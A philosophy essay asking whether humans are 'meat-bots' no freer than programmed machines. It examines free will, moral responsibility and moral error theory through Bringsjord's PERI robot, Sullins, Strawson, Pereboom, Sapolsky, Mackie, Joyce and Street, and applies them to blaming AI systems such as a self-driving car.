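# Are Humans Meat-Bots? Free Will, the Reality of Ethics and the Moral Agency of Machines

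## The argument that humans are no freer than programmed machines

A moral agent is a being whose own actions can be morally right or wrong. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers who deny that machines are moral agents often compare them to bridges. When a bridge falls down, people blame the engineer, and these philosophers argue that a machine likewise only does what somebody programmed it to do. A common reply is that humans are no freer, since nobody chooses their genes, parents or brain chemistry. Some people put this bluntly by calling humans meat-bots, machines made of flesh whose genes, upbringing and brain processes fix what they do. The dispute about human freedom is very old, but the comparison with machines is newer. One of its clearest versions involves a robot holding a globe.

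The robot, PERI, belonged to the laboratory of Selmer Bringsjord, who works on AI and cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. PERI can keep hold of the globe, which stands for doing something morally good, or drop it, which stands for doing something bad. A program written by humans determines which it does. Bringsjord argued that PERI could surprise those humans only if they added a random factor, and then that factor would determine the outcome and PERI would still have chosen nothing. He concluded that because everything the robot does is either programmed or random, it never chooses freely and so is not a moral agent. This account of his argument comes from *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* by the philosopher John Sullins (2006). Bringsjord's paper dates from a symposium held by AAAI (2005), the American association of AI researchers.

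*The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020) describes a second test, in which PERI did whatever a prover showed to be advisable. A prover is a program that deduces conclusions from the facts and rules it holds. Acting on these deductions looks much more like acting for a reason, but Bringsjord's verdict did not change, because humans had built the prover too.

Even some people who think a machine could be free accept that randomness does not make an act free. *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) states that random action is not free action, and that if free will is compatible with physical law, it must be possible in principle to build a machine that has something like it. *Can A Robot Have Free Will?* (2017) requires an internal means of choosing among options and rules out mere chance as that means. The main dispute is therefore over the other half of the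 dilemma, the claim that a programmed act cannot be free.

The word "programmed" is ambiguous here. A contributor writing for the National Humanities Center (2011) separates programmed behaviour from canned behaviour. Behaviour is canned if someone anticipated every situation and supplied a movement for each. PERI's hold-or-drop routine is close to that. Most programs instead contain rules for combining inputs, which the computer applies repeatedly to combinations that nobody considered beforehand. Systems that learn from data are even less like the canned case. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the programmer of such a system does not really know which patterns in the data it has used. "It only does what somebody programmed it to do" is therefore false of a learning system if it means that somebody foresaw and picked each action. It may still be true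 in the sense that everything the system does traces back to causes the system did not choose, but in that sense it seems to be true of people as well.

Sullins writes that socialisation is "a kind of programming", and that human beliefs, goals and desires are the products of culture, environment, education and brain chemistry. If PERI's origins disqualify it from moral agency, he argues, "then we are not moral agents either". He concludes that the demand for robust free will must be a red herring where moral agency is concerned. His next sentence is more careful, saying that robots and humans may both lack free will, so he is reluctant to make it a necessary condition. His argument supports only this more careful claim. The comparison with PERI shows that a strict free-will requirement might exclude humans, but that is a reason to drop the requirement only if we also assume that humans certainly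 are moral agents.

The passage dates from the original article of December 2006. A later text, with references up to 2009, repeats it word for word. In the later text, Sullins added a reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had complained that the position needlessly complicates assigning responsibility for immoral actions.

The reply does not show that Bringsjord is inconsistent, because in *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* he denies that persons are automata, on grounds that include free will, Gödel and introspection. He would say that PERI and its programmers are different sorts of thing, and that Sullins has assumed the opposite. The reply does work against someone who accepts that humans are products of their causes but still says a machine is not free because it is programmed.

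### The argument in steps

Written out, the parity argument runs as follows.

1. Programming disqualifies a machine from moral agency, because it means that causes the machine did not choose produce everything it does.
2. Causes that humans did not choose (genes, upbringing, brain chemistry) produce everything that humans do, to the same extent.
3. We must judge like cases alike.
4. So, on this ground, either humans and machines are both disqualified or neither is.

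The arguer borrows the premise about programming from the person who objects to machine agency, to see where it leads. The argument then depends on why programming is supposed to disqualify a machine. If the reason is, for instance, that another mind designed the machine's aims for a purpose, then the premise about humans no longer matches it. Simon argues this against Sullins, saying that parents do not pick their child's genes, whereas programmers decide what a robot can do. Whether that difference in history matters to responsibility is a separate question, but "to the same extent" is the part of the argument most open to attack.

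The argument does not require determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If some events in the brain are pure chance, a human is like PERI with the random factor added, and by Bringsjord's own reasoning chance does not turn an outcome into a choice. Quantum physics, which people often raise here, does not obviously answer the argument.

To escape this argument, humans would need to make a kind of choice that neither prior causes nor chance can account for. Libertarians about free will, who are unrelated to political libertarians, believe that humans do make such choices. They hold that humans have free will and that free will requires determinism to be false. Hanna (2024) is a clear example. In *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism*, he tells readers who think they are both determined and free that they are wrong, and promises a proof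 that "incompatibilistic real free agency really exists".

Hanna argues against compatibilism, the view that free will and responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. For compatibilists, whether an action is free depends on what sort of causes it has, and in particular on whether it came about through the agent's own aims and under the agent's control. A simulated robot illustrates this. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord (2015), in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, granted that program and environment presumably determine everything a robot does. They wrote that whether it could be free therefore depends on whether freedom is compatible with determinism, a question they set aside. They then modeled a robot with an obligation to help injured comrades and a virus that forces it to assault any comrade it tries to help. In one run, the robot could not tell its own acts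 from forced ones. It attacked, and its rules for reading intentions implied that it had meant both to help and to harm. In another run, it compared its conduct with the intention it had formed, found that they did not match, and shut itself down.

The robot's code and circumstances determined what it did in both runs. A compatibilist can still say that the robot had a kind of control in the second run that it lacked in the first, and that this is the difference that matters. Bello and colleagues were modelling features that people look for when they judge how free a choice was, so the simulation does not establish that the robot was free.

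If it holds, the argument would disqualify both humans and machines from moral agency. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, report the standard view that adult humans are moral agents responsible for their actions, while animals, robots and collectives are not. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for what one did, and many accounts include it in the definition of a moral agent. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* explicitly defines a moral agent by the properties that make something accountable for its behaviour.

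Blame can be justified because it is useful or because it is deserved. Scolding a three-year-old may be useful even if the child does not deserve it. An adult who cheats a friend seems to deserve the friend's anger, whether or not the anger does any good. The parity argument is a much stronger objection to deserved blame than to useful blame, because blame can change how people act even if they did not choose the causes of their actions. Praise and punishment might also change the behaviour of some machines.

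### What the argument does not prove

If every step holds, the argument removes one objection to machine agency, but it does not show that any machine is a moral agent. If unchosen causes do not disqualify humans, they do not disqualify PERI or a thermostat either, yet a thermostat is still not a moral agent because it lacks whatever else a moral agent needs. Sullins accepts this. He adds three requirements of his own (autonomy, intention and responsibility) and says that bacteria, computer viruses and simple autonomous robots do not become responsible agents by being autonomous.

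The argument also cannot settle whether humans are moral agents. Someone certain that they are will conclude that having unchosen causes cannot disqualify anyone, while someone certain that unchosen causes do disqualify people will conclude that there are no human moral agents. Both can accept the same steps, but they differ over which belief they would sooner give up.

The words "on this ground" limit the claim, since humans and machines could still differ in freedom on some other ground, and either could be the freer. Joseph Emile Nadeau, whose paper Sullins discusses, thought machines would be. For Nadeau, an action is free only if it rests on reasons the agent has fully thought out, and only an agent that runs on a strictly logical theorem prover can act this way. On his view, human brains contain no such device, so the first true moral agents on earth would be androids. Sullins objects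 in a footnote that anyone trained in logic has a theorem prover of sorts, so at least some humans would qualify.

In PERI's second test, Bringsjord gave his robot more or less the equipment that Nadeau asks for, but denied that it was free. Nadeau looks at how a decision comes about, and Bringsjord at who built the thing that makes it. The parity argument addresses only Bringsjord's objection, and doesn't answer critics who say that machines reason badly or understand nothing.

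Philosophers have made parity arguments about other supposed differences between humans and machines, with the same limits. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) defends what it calls the goose-gander thesis, that every objection to conscious experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in humans. Even if the thesis is right, it does not show that a given machine feels anything.

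A different version of the argument starts from behaviour rather than causes. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagined a fully programmed android whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's, and thought it rational to regard it as an object rather than a responsible agent. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* uses the same example to argue the opposite. It holds that whatever makes us think we are responsible is equally true of such an android, so there is no reason to treat it differently. This version goes further than Sullins's, since it would give a positive reason to count the android as a responsible agent. It also requires far more of the machine, because the paper concedes that Wolf's conclusion would be plausible if people could tell the android from a person by its behaviour.

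A classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, makes it easier to see how much a machine might still lack. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can take in ethical information about many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human.

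The quarrel over PERI concerns the last of these kinds, and only one of its distinguishing features, free will. *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020) gives a similar list as the standard conception of a moral agent: rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experiences. Even if the argument about free will succeeds, a machine would still need consciousness to meet this conception. Moor thought that robot ethics could proceed without settling these questions. A chess program needs no free will to play championship chess, and he saw no reason why a robot should need it to make good ethical decisions. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the robot would deserve any credit for those decisions.

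### Two claims inside "meat-bot"

People who call humans meat-bots often mean both that humans are not free and that ethics is an illusion. The parity argument concerns only the first claim, since its premises are about what causes conduct, not whether anything is really right or wrong.

A person can deny free will without denying that ethics is real, or the reverse. For example, a prison doctor might believe that genes and upbringing fixed every crime her patients committed, and that none of them deserves to suffer for it. She can still believe that it is wrong, as a matter of fact, for a guard to beat them, because of what the beating does to them.

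A person can believe in free will and still deny that there are ethical facts. Someone who believes that a shoplifter could have walked away, and that the future was open until the moment of the theft, may also think that "stealing is wrong" states no fact. Similarly, an atheist thinks that a person who worked on the Sabbath was free to rest, but that there is no such thing as sin.

Some philosophers infer one claim from the other, on the principle that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. But this inference needs an extra premise, which the word "meat-bot" does not provide.

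### Possible responses

Once the two claims are apart, the responses to the parity argument are fairly easy to sort.

- Free-will sceptics accept that both are disqualified: nobody, human or machine, has the free will needed to deserve praise or blame.
- Moral error theorists hold that moral judgments aim to state facts and are all false, so that neither humans nor machines ever act rightly or wrongly.
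- Compatibilists reject the premise about programming, since on their view an action can have unchosen causes and still be free, in a human or in a suitable machine.
- Sullins and others say that moral agency never required free will, so that its absence counts against no one.
- Libertarians reject the premise about humans, because they think that human choice is different in kind from anything a program does.
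- Defenders of a history condition, which requires that an agent's values were not acquired in the wrong way, say that a designer's plan undermines responsibility and that genes and upbringing do not.
- Those who make consciousness a requirement can grant the whole argument and exclude machines anyway, if machines have no experiences.

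## The view that neither humans nor machines deserve blame

Free-will sceptics accept the parity argument and conclude that nobody, human or machine, deserves praise or blame. They reject what Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, in *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, call basic desert, the idea that a person who knowingly does wrong deserves blame just for having done it. Caruso's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), isolates this idea with a thought experiment. An all-knowing judge hands out rewards and punishments after death, when they can no longer deter or reform anybody. The judge could be right to treat a murderer even slightly worse than a nurse only if the murderer deserved it, and sceptics think the judge would not be right to do so.

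### Strawson's Basic Argument

The best-known argument for this view is Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, which does not depend on determinism. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) argues that nothing can cause itself, that people would have to have caused themselves in certain mental respects to be truly responsible, and that nobody therefore is. By true responsibility he means the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that someone could deserve eternal torment or eternal bliss for what they did. The argument does not require belief in hell, which he uses only to show how strong a notion of desert he has in mind.

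In the longer form of his argument, Strawson explains why people would have to create themselves. He imagines a woman who goes to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note and finds someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. Suppose the woman keeps her money.

1. She acts for a reason, and what she does depends on how she is mentally. She cares more about the cake than about the strangers whom Oxfam would help.
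2. To be truly responsible for keeping the money, she must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that mattered.
3. To be truly responsible for being like that, she must have consciously chosen to be so, and succeeded in making herself so.
4. She could only have made that choice if she already had preferences, values or other pro-attitudes (states that move an agent towards something) to choose by.
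5. She must be truly responsible for those earlier pro-attitudes too, so she must have chosen them as well, by the light of still earlier ones.
6. This regress never stops, and nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. So she is not truly responsible for keeping the money, and nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson accepts that people change. The woman might feel ashamed and give to charity every month until she becomes generous. But her shame and her success would both come from how she already was, and ultimately from heredity and early experience. If chance also played a part, she would merely be lucky. He also accepts that she will still feel, on the steps of the shop, that the choice is entirely up to her.

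These steps apply to machines as well as humans. A machine that rewrote its own goals would need existing goals to guide the changes, and those would have come from its makers, its training or chance. The argument is therefore broader than Sullins's comparison with PERI, since its conclusion covers any finite agent that acts for reasons, whatever its origin.

### Why critics reject the second step

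Strawson's opponents mostly attack step 2, as he expects. It is hard to deny that people act as they do because of how they are, and once step 2 is accepted, the regress follows fairly quickly. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman collects critics' reasons for rejecting step 2. Some believe that a person can cause a decision directly, with a kind of control that does not depend on having chosen her character. Others are more confident that responsibility is possible than that step 2 is true. The most common objection is that step 2 sets a stricter condition for responsibility than anyone ordinarily does.

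Strawson replies to at least one version of the idea that people can rise above their characters. In this version, a self separate from the woman's character considers her inclinations and then decides. Strawson's reply is that this self still decides as it does because of how it is, or else partly by chance, so the regress begins again.

Step 2 of Strawson's argument requires the agent to be responsible only for the part of her mental make-up that explains what she did, as Hartman concedes, following Michael Istvan. Critics who find the step too demanding sometimes read Strawson as requiring control over every factor that contributes to an action, which would include the sun's not going out.

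Hartman himself objects to the support for step 2. Strawson says that ordinary thinking already contains step 2, and he cites Kant and Sartre as people who accepted something like it. Hartman argues that ordinary thinking both supports and conflicts with it. In one example, two people would each stop to help a beggar if they had had a good upbringing, but only one was lucky enough to have one, and she stops. Most of us think she deserves more praise than the other person, although she did not choose her upbringing, whereas step 2 implies that she deserves none.

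Hartman suspects that step 2 seems plausible because people generalise from the wrong cases. Susan Wolf described a boy called JoJo whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to share his values. As an adult JoJo sends people to torture chambers on a whim, and many people feel that his upbringing excuses him at least partly. JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to understand moral reasons, whereas an ordinary upbringing gives a child that ability, so his case doesn't show that every unchosen upbringing excuses. On Hartman's account, children who acquire this ability become slightly responsible for what they do. Their actions help to shape their characters, for which they also become slightly responsible, and their responsibility grows in this way until they are fully responsible adults.

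Strawson would answer that this describes something real, but not true responsibility. He thinks it is exactly as just to punish people for their actions as for their natural hair colour. The comparison seems hasty to me, since argument sometimes changes how people act but never their hair colour, though Strawson could reply that this makes blame useful, not deserved. He has shown that people do not create themselves. The two sides disagree about whether people would have to create themselves to deserve blame, and Hartman's cases suggest that appealing to common sense won't settle it.

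### Pereboom's argument by elimination

Pereboom and Caruso reach a similar conclusion without relying on step 2. They defend hard incompatibilism, the view that, whether or not determinism is true, people lack the control that basic desert requires. If determinism is true, causes beyond people's control settle every decision, and Pereboom and Caruso see no relevant difference between this and a manipulator settling it. If some decisions are undetermined, they argue, the person making such a decision cannot settle whether it occurs.

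The remaining possibility is that people themselves, rather than events inside them, cause their decisions. Pereboom and Caruso accept that this could in theory give people the control they need to deserve blame, but argue that it does not fit our best physical theories. So they think deserved blame could have existed but almost certainly does not, whereas Strawson thinks it could not exist. Their position is more modest than his, but it can fail in more ways, because it depends on the comparison with manipulation and on what physics allows. They do not rely on the well-known experiments that supposedly show the brain deciding before the person does, and they think those experiments fail to refute free will.

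### Sapolsky's case from biology

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argued for the same conclusion in his book *Determined* (2023). He starts with the causes of our behavior that we don't choose, such as our genes, the womb we grew in, our parents' income, our hormone levels this morning and whether our ancestors were farmers or herders. Sapolsky thinks that once we combine the results from all the relevant sciences, "there's no room for free will". He asks readers to picture a graduation ceremony with a man collecting garbage at the back. He argues that if the man had swapped genes, wombs and childhoods with one of the graduates, they would have swapped places at the ceremony too.

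Sapolsky also argues that people can learn to live without blame, since they have already begun to. They once held those with epilepsy and schizophrenia responsible for their conditions, and stopped when they learned the causes. He expects people to stop assigning blame for the rest of human behaviour too, as science explains more of it.

The compatibilist John Martin Fischer, reviewing *Determined*, found no argument in it against compatibilism. Sapolsky challenges his opponents to show him a neuron whose activity is independent of its whole biological past, which defines free will as requiring determinism to be false and so rules out compatibilism by definition. The swap at the graduation ceremony illustrates what determinism would imply, but Fischer asks why it should follow that either the graduate or the man with the cans acts unfreely. He also denies that the history of epilepsy supports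 a general rule, because it shows that certain causes excuse people, and the causes of epilepsy differ from the brain processes that let people reason about what to do. Hartman made much the same objection about JoJo.

Sapolsky replies to compatibilists mostly by questioning their motives. He suspects that many of them believe in free will because the alternative would be depressing. Fischer answers that this is not why he believes in it, and in any case such a motive would not show that compatibilism is false.

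Fischer seems right about the book, but a sceptic can fill the gap with an argument from Strawson or Pereboom. The biology then helps to show what "how she is" consists of and how little of it anyone chose. Fischer admits that the detail draws readers towards scepticism, but he wonders whether this is more than a framing effect, a reaction to how Sapolsky presents the facts.

### What sceptics keep

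Pereboom and Caruso reject desert, but they would still ask a wrongdoer why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, and if his answers were poor, they would ask him to apologise and reform. They give three purposes for this, all concerned with the future: protecting people from further harm, improving the wrongdoer's character (which they call moral formation) and repairing his relationship with those he hurt. The wrongdoer can feel deep sorrow instead of guilt and resolve to change, while his victims can feel disappointment and concern instead of resentment. Some gratitude remains too, since people can thank a small child for a kindness without thinking that the child deserves credit.

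Crime is a harder problem for this view, and Pereboom addresses it by comparing detention with quarantine. A woman carrying a dangerous infection does not deserve confinement, but other people may confine her because they have a right to protect themselves. He thinks the same right can justify detaining a dangerous offender, even though the offender does not deserve to suffer. The comparison also limits the state, which must use the least restrictive measure that keeps others safe. For a minor crime, that may be no more than monitoring. The state must also try to rehabilitate the offender, as doctors try to cure a patient in quarantine, and may not make his life more miserable than safety requires. Pereboom and Caruso think this rules out the death penalty and the most common kinds of prison. Caruso adds that governments should put prevention first, as with epidemics, by reducing poverty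 and improving schools and mental health care.

Fischer's main objection is that, on the quarantine model, nobody may detain an offender who has become safe. Anders Breivik murdered sixty-nine people, mostly teenagers, at a summer camp in Norway, and received a sentence of twenty-one years. One survivor said that Breivik should go free after serving it if he was no longer dangerous. Fischer finds this jarring, and asks whether Hitler should have walked free if he had sincerely recanted. I think a defender of quarantine has to answer yes, at least where release would endanger nobody. Someone who already believes in desert will take this as a refutation, but the sceptic has argued against the very feeling that makes the answer jarring.

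Michael Corrado, who also rejects basic desert, objects that the model treats all offenders as ill, including those who can control their behaviour by thinking about reasons. He adds that the state would have to compensate the people it detained, at enormous cost, and that it could detain too many people, since being dangerous would be sufficient grounds. This last point worries me most. Health officials can quarantine a carrier who has infected nobody, so the comparison seems to allow the detention of someone who has committed no crime. The requirement to use the least restrictive measure limits what the state may do to such a person, but the state could still restrict him.

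Pereboom and Caruso reply to the charge about illness that many of the traits they want to change, such as a lack of sympathy, are not illnesses. They also want treatment to engage an offender's capacity to respond to reasons, unlike the treatment in *A Clockwork Orange*, which bypasses that capacity by giving a violent criminal a nauseating drug while he watches violent films. Corrado prefers a system that allows harsh treatment of such offenders to educate them and deter others. John Lemos (2024) compared the two proposals in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections* and found no reason to think Corrado's is better if nobody has the free will that desert requires.

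### The same harm done by a person and by a machine

Suppose a man in a hurry to get home drives too fast through a crossing and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A week later, a self-driving car does the same thing at the same crossing because it ranks getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges use the example of the car in *The point of blaming AI systems*, where they ask which purposes blame can still serve when its target is a machine.

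If the sceptics are right, neither the man nor the car deserves retribution. Retribution against the car would be difficult even if the sceptics are wrong, because retribution has to harm its target. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame can harm the car, which probably has no experiences and has no obvious desire to avoid blame.

Even if neither the man nor the car deserves blame, protecting the public still justifies restricting both. A court can suspend the man's licence, and a regulator can take the car off the road, along with every other car that runs the same software.

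It also makes sense to try to change how the man and the car drive, but the methods differ. People can show the man what he did to the pedestrian and hope he takes it to heart. An engineer can change the car's ranking of speed and safety, or the car might learn from a record of complaints. Altehenger and Menges suggest that the machine could even be easier to correct, because it would not give in to weakness of will, and a well-programmed one would not try to shift the blame. Altering the man's brain to make him drive slowly would bypass his ability to respond to reasons, which is what Pereboom and Caruso object to in *A Clockwork Orange*. The equivalent change to the car is a routine repair. If a future car could understand an objection to its driving and change its mind, sceptics would have to decide whether they ought to reason with it before reprogramming it.

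The two cases differ most in reconciliation. The man can explain himself, feel sorrow and apologise, and the pedestrian can forgive him. Altehenger and Menges, writing soon after ChatGPT's success, thought that such systems could not explain how they reached their decisions and doubted that they could ask for forgiveness. A language model can now produce a good apology, but the pedestrian may reasonably care whether the model feels any sorrow.

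Some responses do not need the offender's participation. People condemn long-dead slaveholders, and in doing so they work out what they think and show each other what they will not accept. Pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities in the same way, and its passengers can stop trusting it. Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have some reason to blame machines, though other reasons may outweigh it. They treat whether a machine can be blameworthy as a separate question, so a sceptic can accept much of what they say.

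### Whether right and wrong survive

Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian about free will, tells of a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility. When someone stole his books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks nobody can consistently call an act shoddy while denying that the person who did it was responsible.

Pereboom and Caruso disagree, arguing that if a serial killer turned out to have a degenerative brain disease, we might stop blaming him but would still think his killings morally bad. This seems right, but sceptics still need to say what makes the killings morally bad rather than merely harmful, since a landslide can also kill people and nobody calls it immoral. Presumably they would point to the killer's aims and his indifference to his victims. That answer does not require him to deserve blame, and it might also apply to a machine that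 had aims of its own.

Obligation is more difficult, because of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If determinism is true and means that the man could not have slowed down, then it is false that he ought to have. It may follow that he did nothing wrong, although what he did was bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to the principle that "ought" implies "can". The sceptic Bruce Waller rejects the principle, and several teams of researchers have found that ordinary people reject it too. Participants judged that someone could be obliged to do what she was unable to do, but they were much less ready to blame her for failing. Pereboom keeps the principle and reinterprets it. On his reading, "you ought to slow down" recommends slowing down in future, and it makes sense as long as nobody knows that the driver won't. Saying it may even help to make the driver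 slow down. The same words could serve the same purpose for a car, provided that the car could process them and adjust.

Pereboom's reading works well for advice but much less well for "he ought to have slowed down", because the accident has already happened and there is nothing left to recommend. Sceptics who follow him can still say that the man drove badly and should drive differently tomorrow, but they seem to lose part of what people ordinarily mean when they call an action wrong. Pereboom and Caruso think judgments of good and bad are arguably enough for moral practice. Fischer doubts that these judgments can be separated so neatly from the rest of morality. He points out that Sapolsky calls viewing people without judgment a "moral imperative" for himself, and asks how there can be such an imperative if nobody is to blame for ignoring it.

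### The differences that remain

Sapolsky writes that hating a person for what they have done is sadder than hating the sky for storming. Fischer complains that this blurs the difference between Hitler and the weather. That is a fair criticism of Sapolsky's sentence, but sceptics can still accept the difference. People can reason with a murderer, sometimes successfully, but not with a storm. As Altehenger and Menges note, Pereboom doubts that people have the kind of agency that desert requires, but he does not doubt that they act on their beliefs and desires.

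Machines and people can differ in these other respects even if neither deserves blame. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats many animals as having free will, but argues that moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, the capacity to think in moral terms, which animals largely lack. A sceptic could reject the idea that anyone deserves blame and still use this account to ask whether the car understands why a broken leg matters. The man does understand, and he would suffer if the state locked him up. If the car has no experiences, its owner can scrap it without wronging it, but the man is entitled to decent treatment however badly he drives.

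## The view that morality itself is an illusion

When free-will sceptics say that a dangerous driver is entitled to decent treatment, they are making a moral judgment. Moral error theorists, also called moral nihilists, think this judgment is false, like every other moral judgment. They think "it would be wrong to beat him" is false just as "a witch made him crash" is false, because neither wrongness nor witches exist.

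### An illusion that makes people cooperate

People who call ethics an illusion usually base the claim on evolution. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson, who argued in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986) that people function better because their genes deceive them into thinking that an objective morality binds everyone. A year earlier they had called ethics "an illusion put in place by natural selection", a line that Ruse uses as an epigraph in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (2009). The deception is figurative. People who feel they must help others, they argue, cooperate more reliably than people who work out the benefit to themselves each time, and our ancestors left more descendants as a result.

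Ruse and Wilson attribute this feeling to what they call epigenetic rules, inherited biases in development that make people more likely to adopt some behaviours than others. Their main moral example is incest between siblings. Children who live closely together until about age six rarely form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated, as in Israeli kibbutzim and in Chinese households that brought up a son with his future bride. Inbreeding harms offspring, so natural selection favoured the inhibition, and societies later reinforced it with taboos.

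This explains why siblings are not attracted to each other better than it explains why people condemn incest between others they have never met, and the condemnation is the part that looks like morality. Ruse and Wilson admit that incest is far from the whole subject, and much of their other evidence concerns things like colour words and phobias.

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection gave humans biases that make some actions feel right and others feel wrong.
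2. Because of these biases, we would think about right and wrong as we do even if there were no objective moral truths.
3. Objective moral truths would therefore be redundant.
4. So there are none, and our sense that there are is an illusion.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. If a man would trust his wife whatever she did, his trust is poor evidence that she is faithful, but it isn't evidence that she is unfaithful. Ruse and Wilson can reply that we should not believe in things that explain nothing, but many realists never thought that moral truths were meant to explain our feelings.

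Ruse and Wilson also reject much of the meat-bot picture. They deny that people are "unthinking genetic robots" and say that no known set of genes dictates a single behaviour and rules out reflection. They do not expect morality to collapse once people learn where it came from, because members of the same species share much the same biases. They imagine another intelligent species that considers cannibalism highly moral, but they do not think individual humans can choose any moral code they like.

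### Mackie's error theory

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against objective morality without relying on evolution. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the claim that there are no objective values. One of his arguments starts from the fact that cultures disagree about moral questions, such as whether to approve of monogamy. Mackie thought it more likely that each culture came to approve of the way it already lived than that one had discovered a fact about marriage that the others had missed. Critics reply that cultures may agree on deeper principles, or that their disagreement has some other explanation.

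Mackie's more famous argument is that objective values would be too strange to exist. Richard Joyce, who also defends the error theory, explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. "Go to bed now" applies only to someone who wants a good night's sleep, whereas "Don't murder children" applies even to someone who enjoys it. Mackie accepted that some demands bind people whatever they want, provided that the demands belong to an institution such as chess or promising. But he did not accept that a demand could hold independently of every institution, as part of the nature of things.

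1. Ordinary moral judgments imply that such demands exist.
2. No such demands exist.
3. So ordinary moral judgments all imply something false.

On the standard reading, Mackie also thought that a moral obligation would have to be a demand of this kind, and concluded that there are none. Berker (2019) argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie never drew this conclusion. Berker counts forty-six places where Mackie states his main thesis as the denial of objective values, and none where he states it as the denial of moral values. Mackie called himself a subjectivist, and later in the book he argued about which actions are right, which would be odd if he thought that none were. On Berker's reading, Mackie believed that moral obligations exist but are human inventions, and that the ordinary error is to think they were there all along.

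The two readings have different consequences for machines. If the standard reading is correct and Mackie was right, nothing a robot or a thief does can be wrong. If Berker's reading is correct, a theft can still be wrong by standards people have made, but whether those standards could apply to a robot remains an open question.

Expressivists reject Mackie's first premise. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) contrasts Mackie with A. J. Ayer, who thought that people who call stealing wrong are only expressing their feelings about it. On Ayer's view, calling stealing wrong is like booing a thief, so it can't be a factual mistake. This makes it hard to understand why people seem to reason about ethics and worry that they have got it wrong.

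### Joyce's argument from the origin of moral beliefs

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Joyce argued that evolution explains moral beliefs whether or not they are true. He compared them to a belief caused by a pill. If you learned that somebody had slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, your belief that he lost might be true, but you should not be confident of it until you had looked it up.

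1. Natural selection explains why humans have moral beliefs, and the explanation works equally well if all those beliefs are false.
2. A belief with an explanation of this kind is unjustified unless there is separate evidence for it.
3. There is no separate evidence for moral beliefs.
4. So moral beliefs are unjustified.

Joyce avoids the gap in Ruse and Wilson's argument because he does not infer that moral beliefs are false. To reach the error theory, he also needs something like Mackie's argument.

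An obvious worry is that the argument proves too much, since natural selection also shaped our eyesight and our ability to count. Joyce answers that those abilities helped our ancestors only because they produced true beliefs. If two lions go into a cave and one comes out, a person who believes the cave is empty is likely to get eaten. But someone who believes he owes a favour to a neighbour who fed him will probably return it, and get fed again, whether or not he really owes anything. This answer seems good for beliefs about lions and caves, but less obviously so for philosophical beliefs. These include the second premise of Joyce's own argument, which concerns what we are justified in believing, and our ancestors' survival did not depend on getting that right.

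### Street's dilemma for moral realists

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the same biology but argues instead against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street does not conclude that value is an illusion.

Street points out that many of our deepest values are ones a biologist would predict. People nearly everywhere think that they have special duties to their own children and that they should return a kindness. If we had evolved more like lions, females might not blame a male for killing their young. In her view, natural selection shaped our basic inclinations rather than giving us finished moral beliefs, and those inclinations then influenced the judgments we make when we reflect. She calls the evolutionary details speculative, and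 her argument depends on something like them being true.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value, or that it led humans towards them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken, unless we have been incredibly lucky.
4. If it led humans towards the truths, it did so because grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce, and there is a better scientific explanation of why we value what we do.
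5. So realists cannot give an acceptable account of how evolution and value are related.

Street compares the influence described in the third step to sailing for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. A natural objection is that humans can steer, because they can think about their values and correct them. Street agrees that people are not "automatons", but says that they can assess some of their values only by relying on others. If natural selection distorted all of them, people would be using distorted values to correct distorted values. This reply seems a little too quick, because people also have to use their eyes to check their eyesight, yet they do find out that they need glasses. But an optician's test has an answer that doesn't depend on the patient's eyes, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in ethics.

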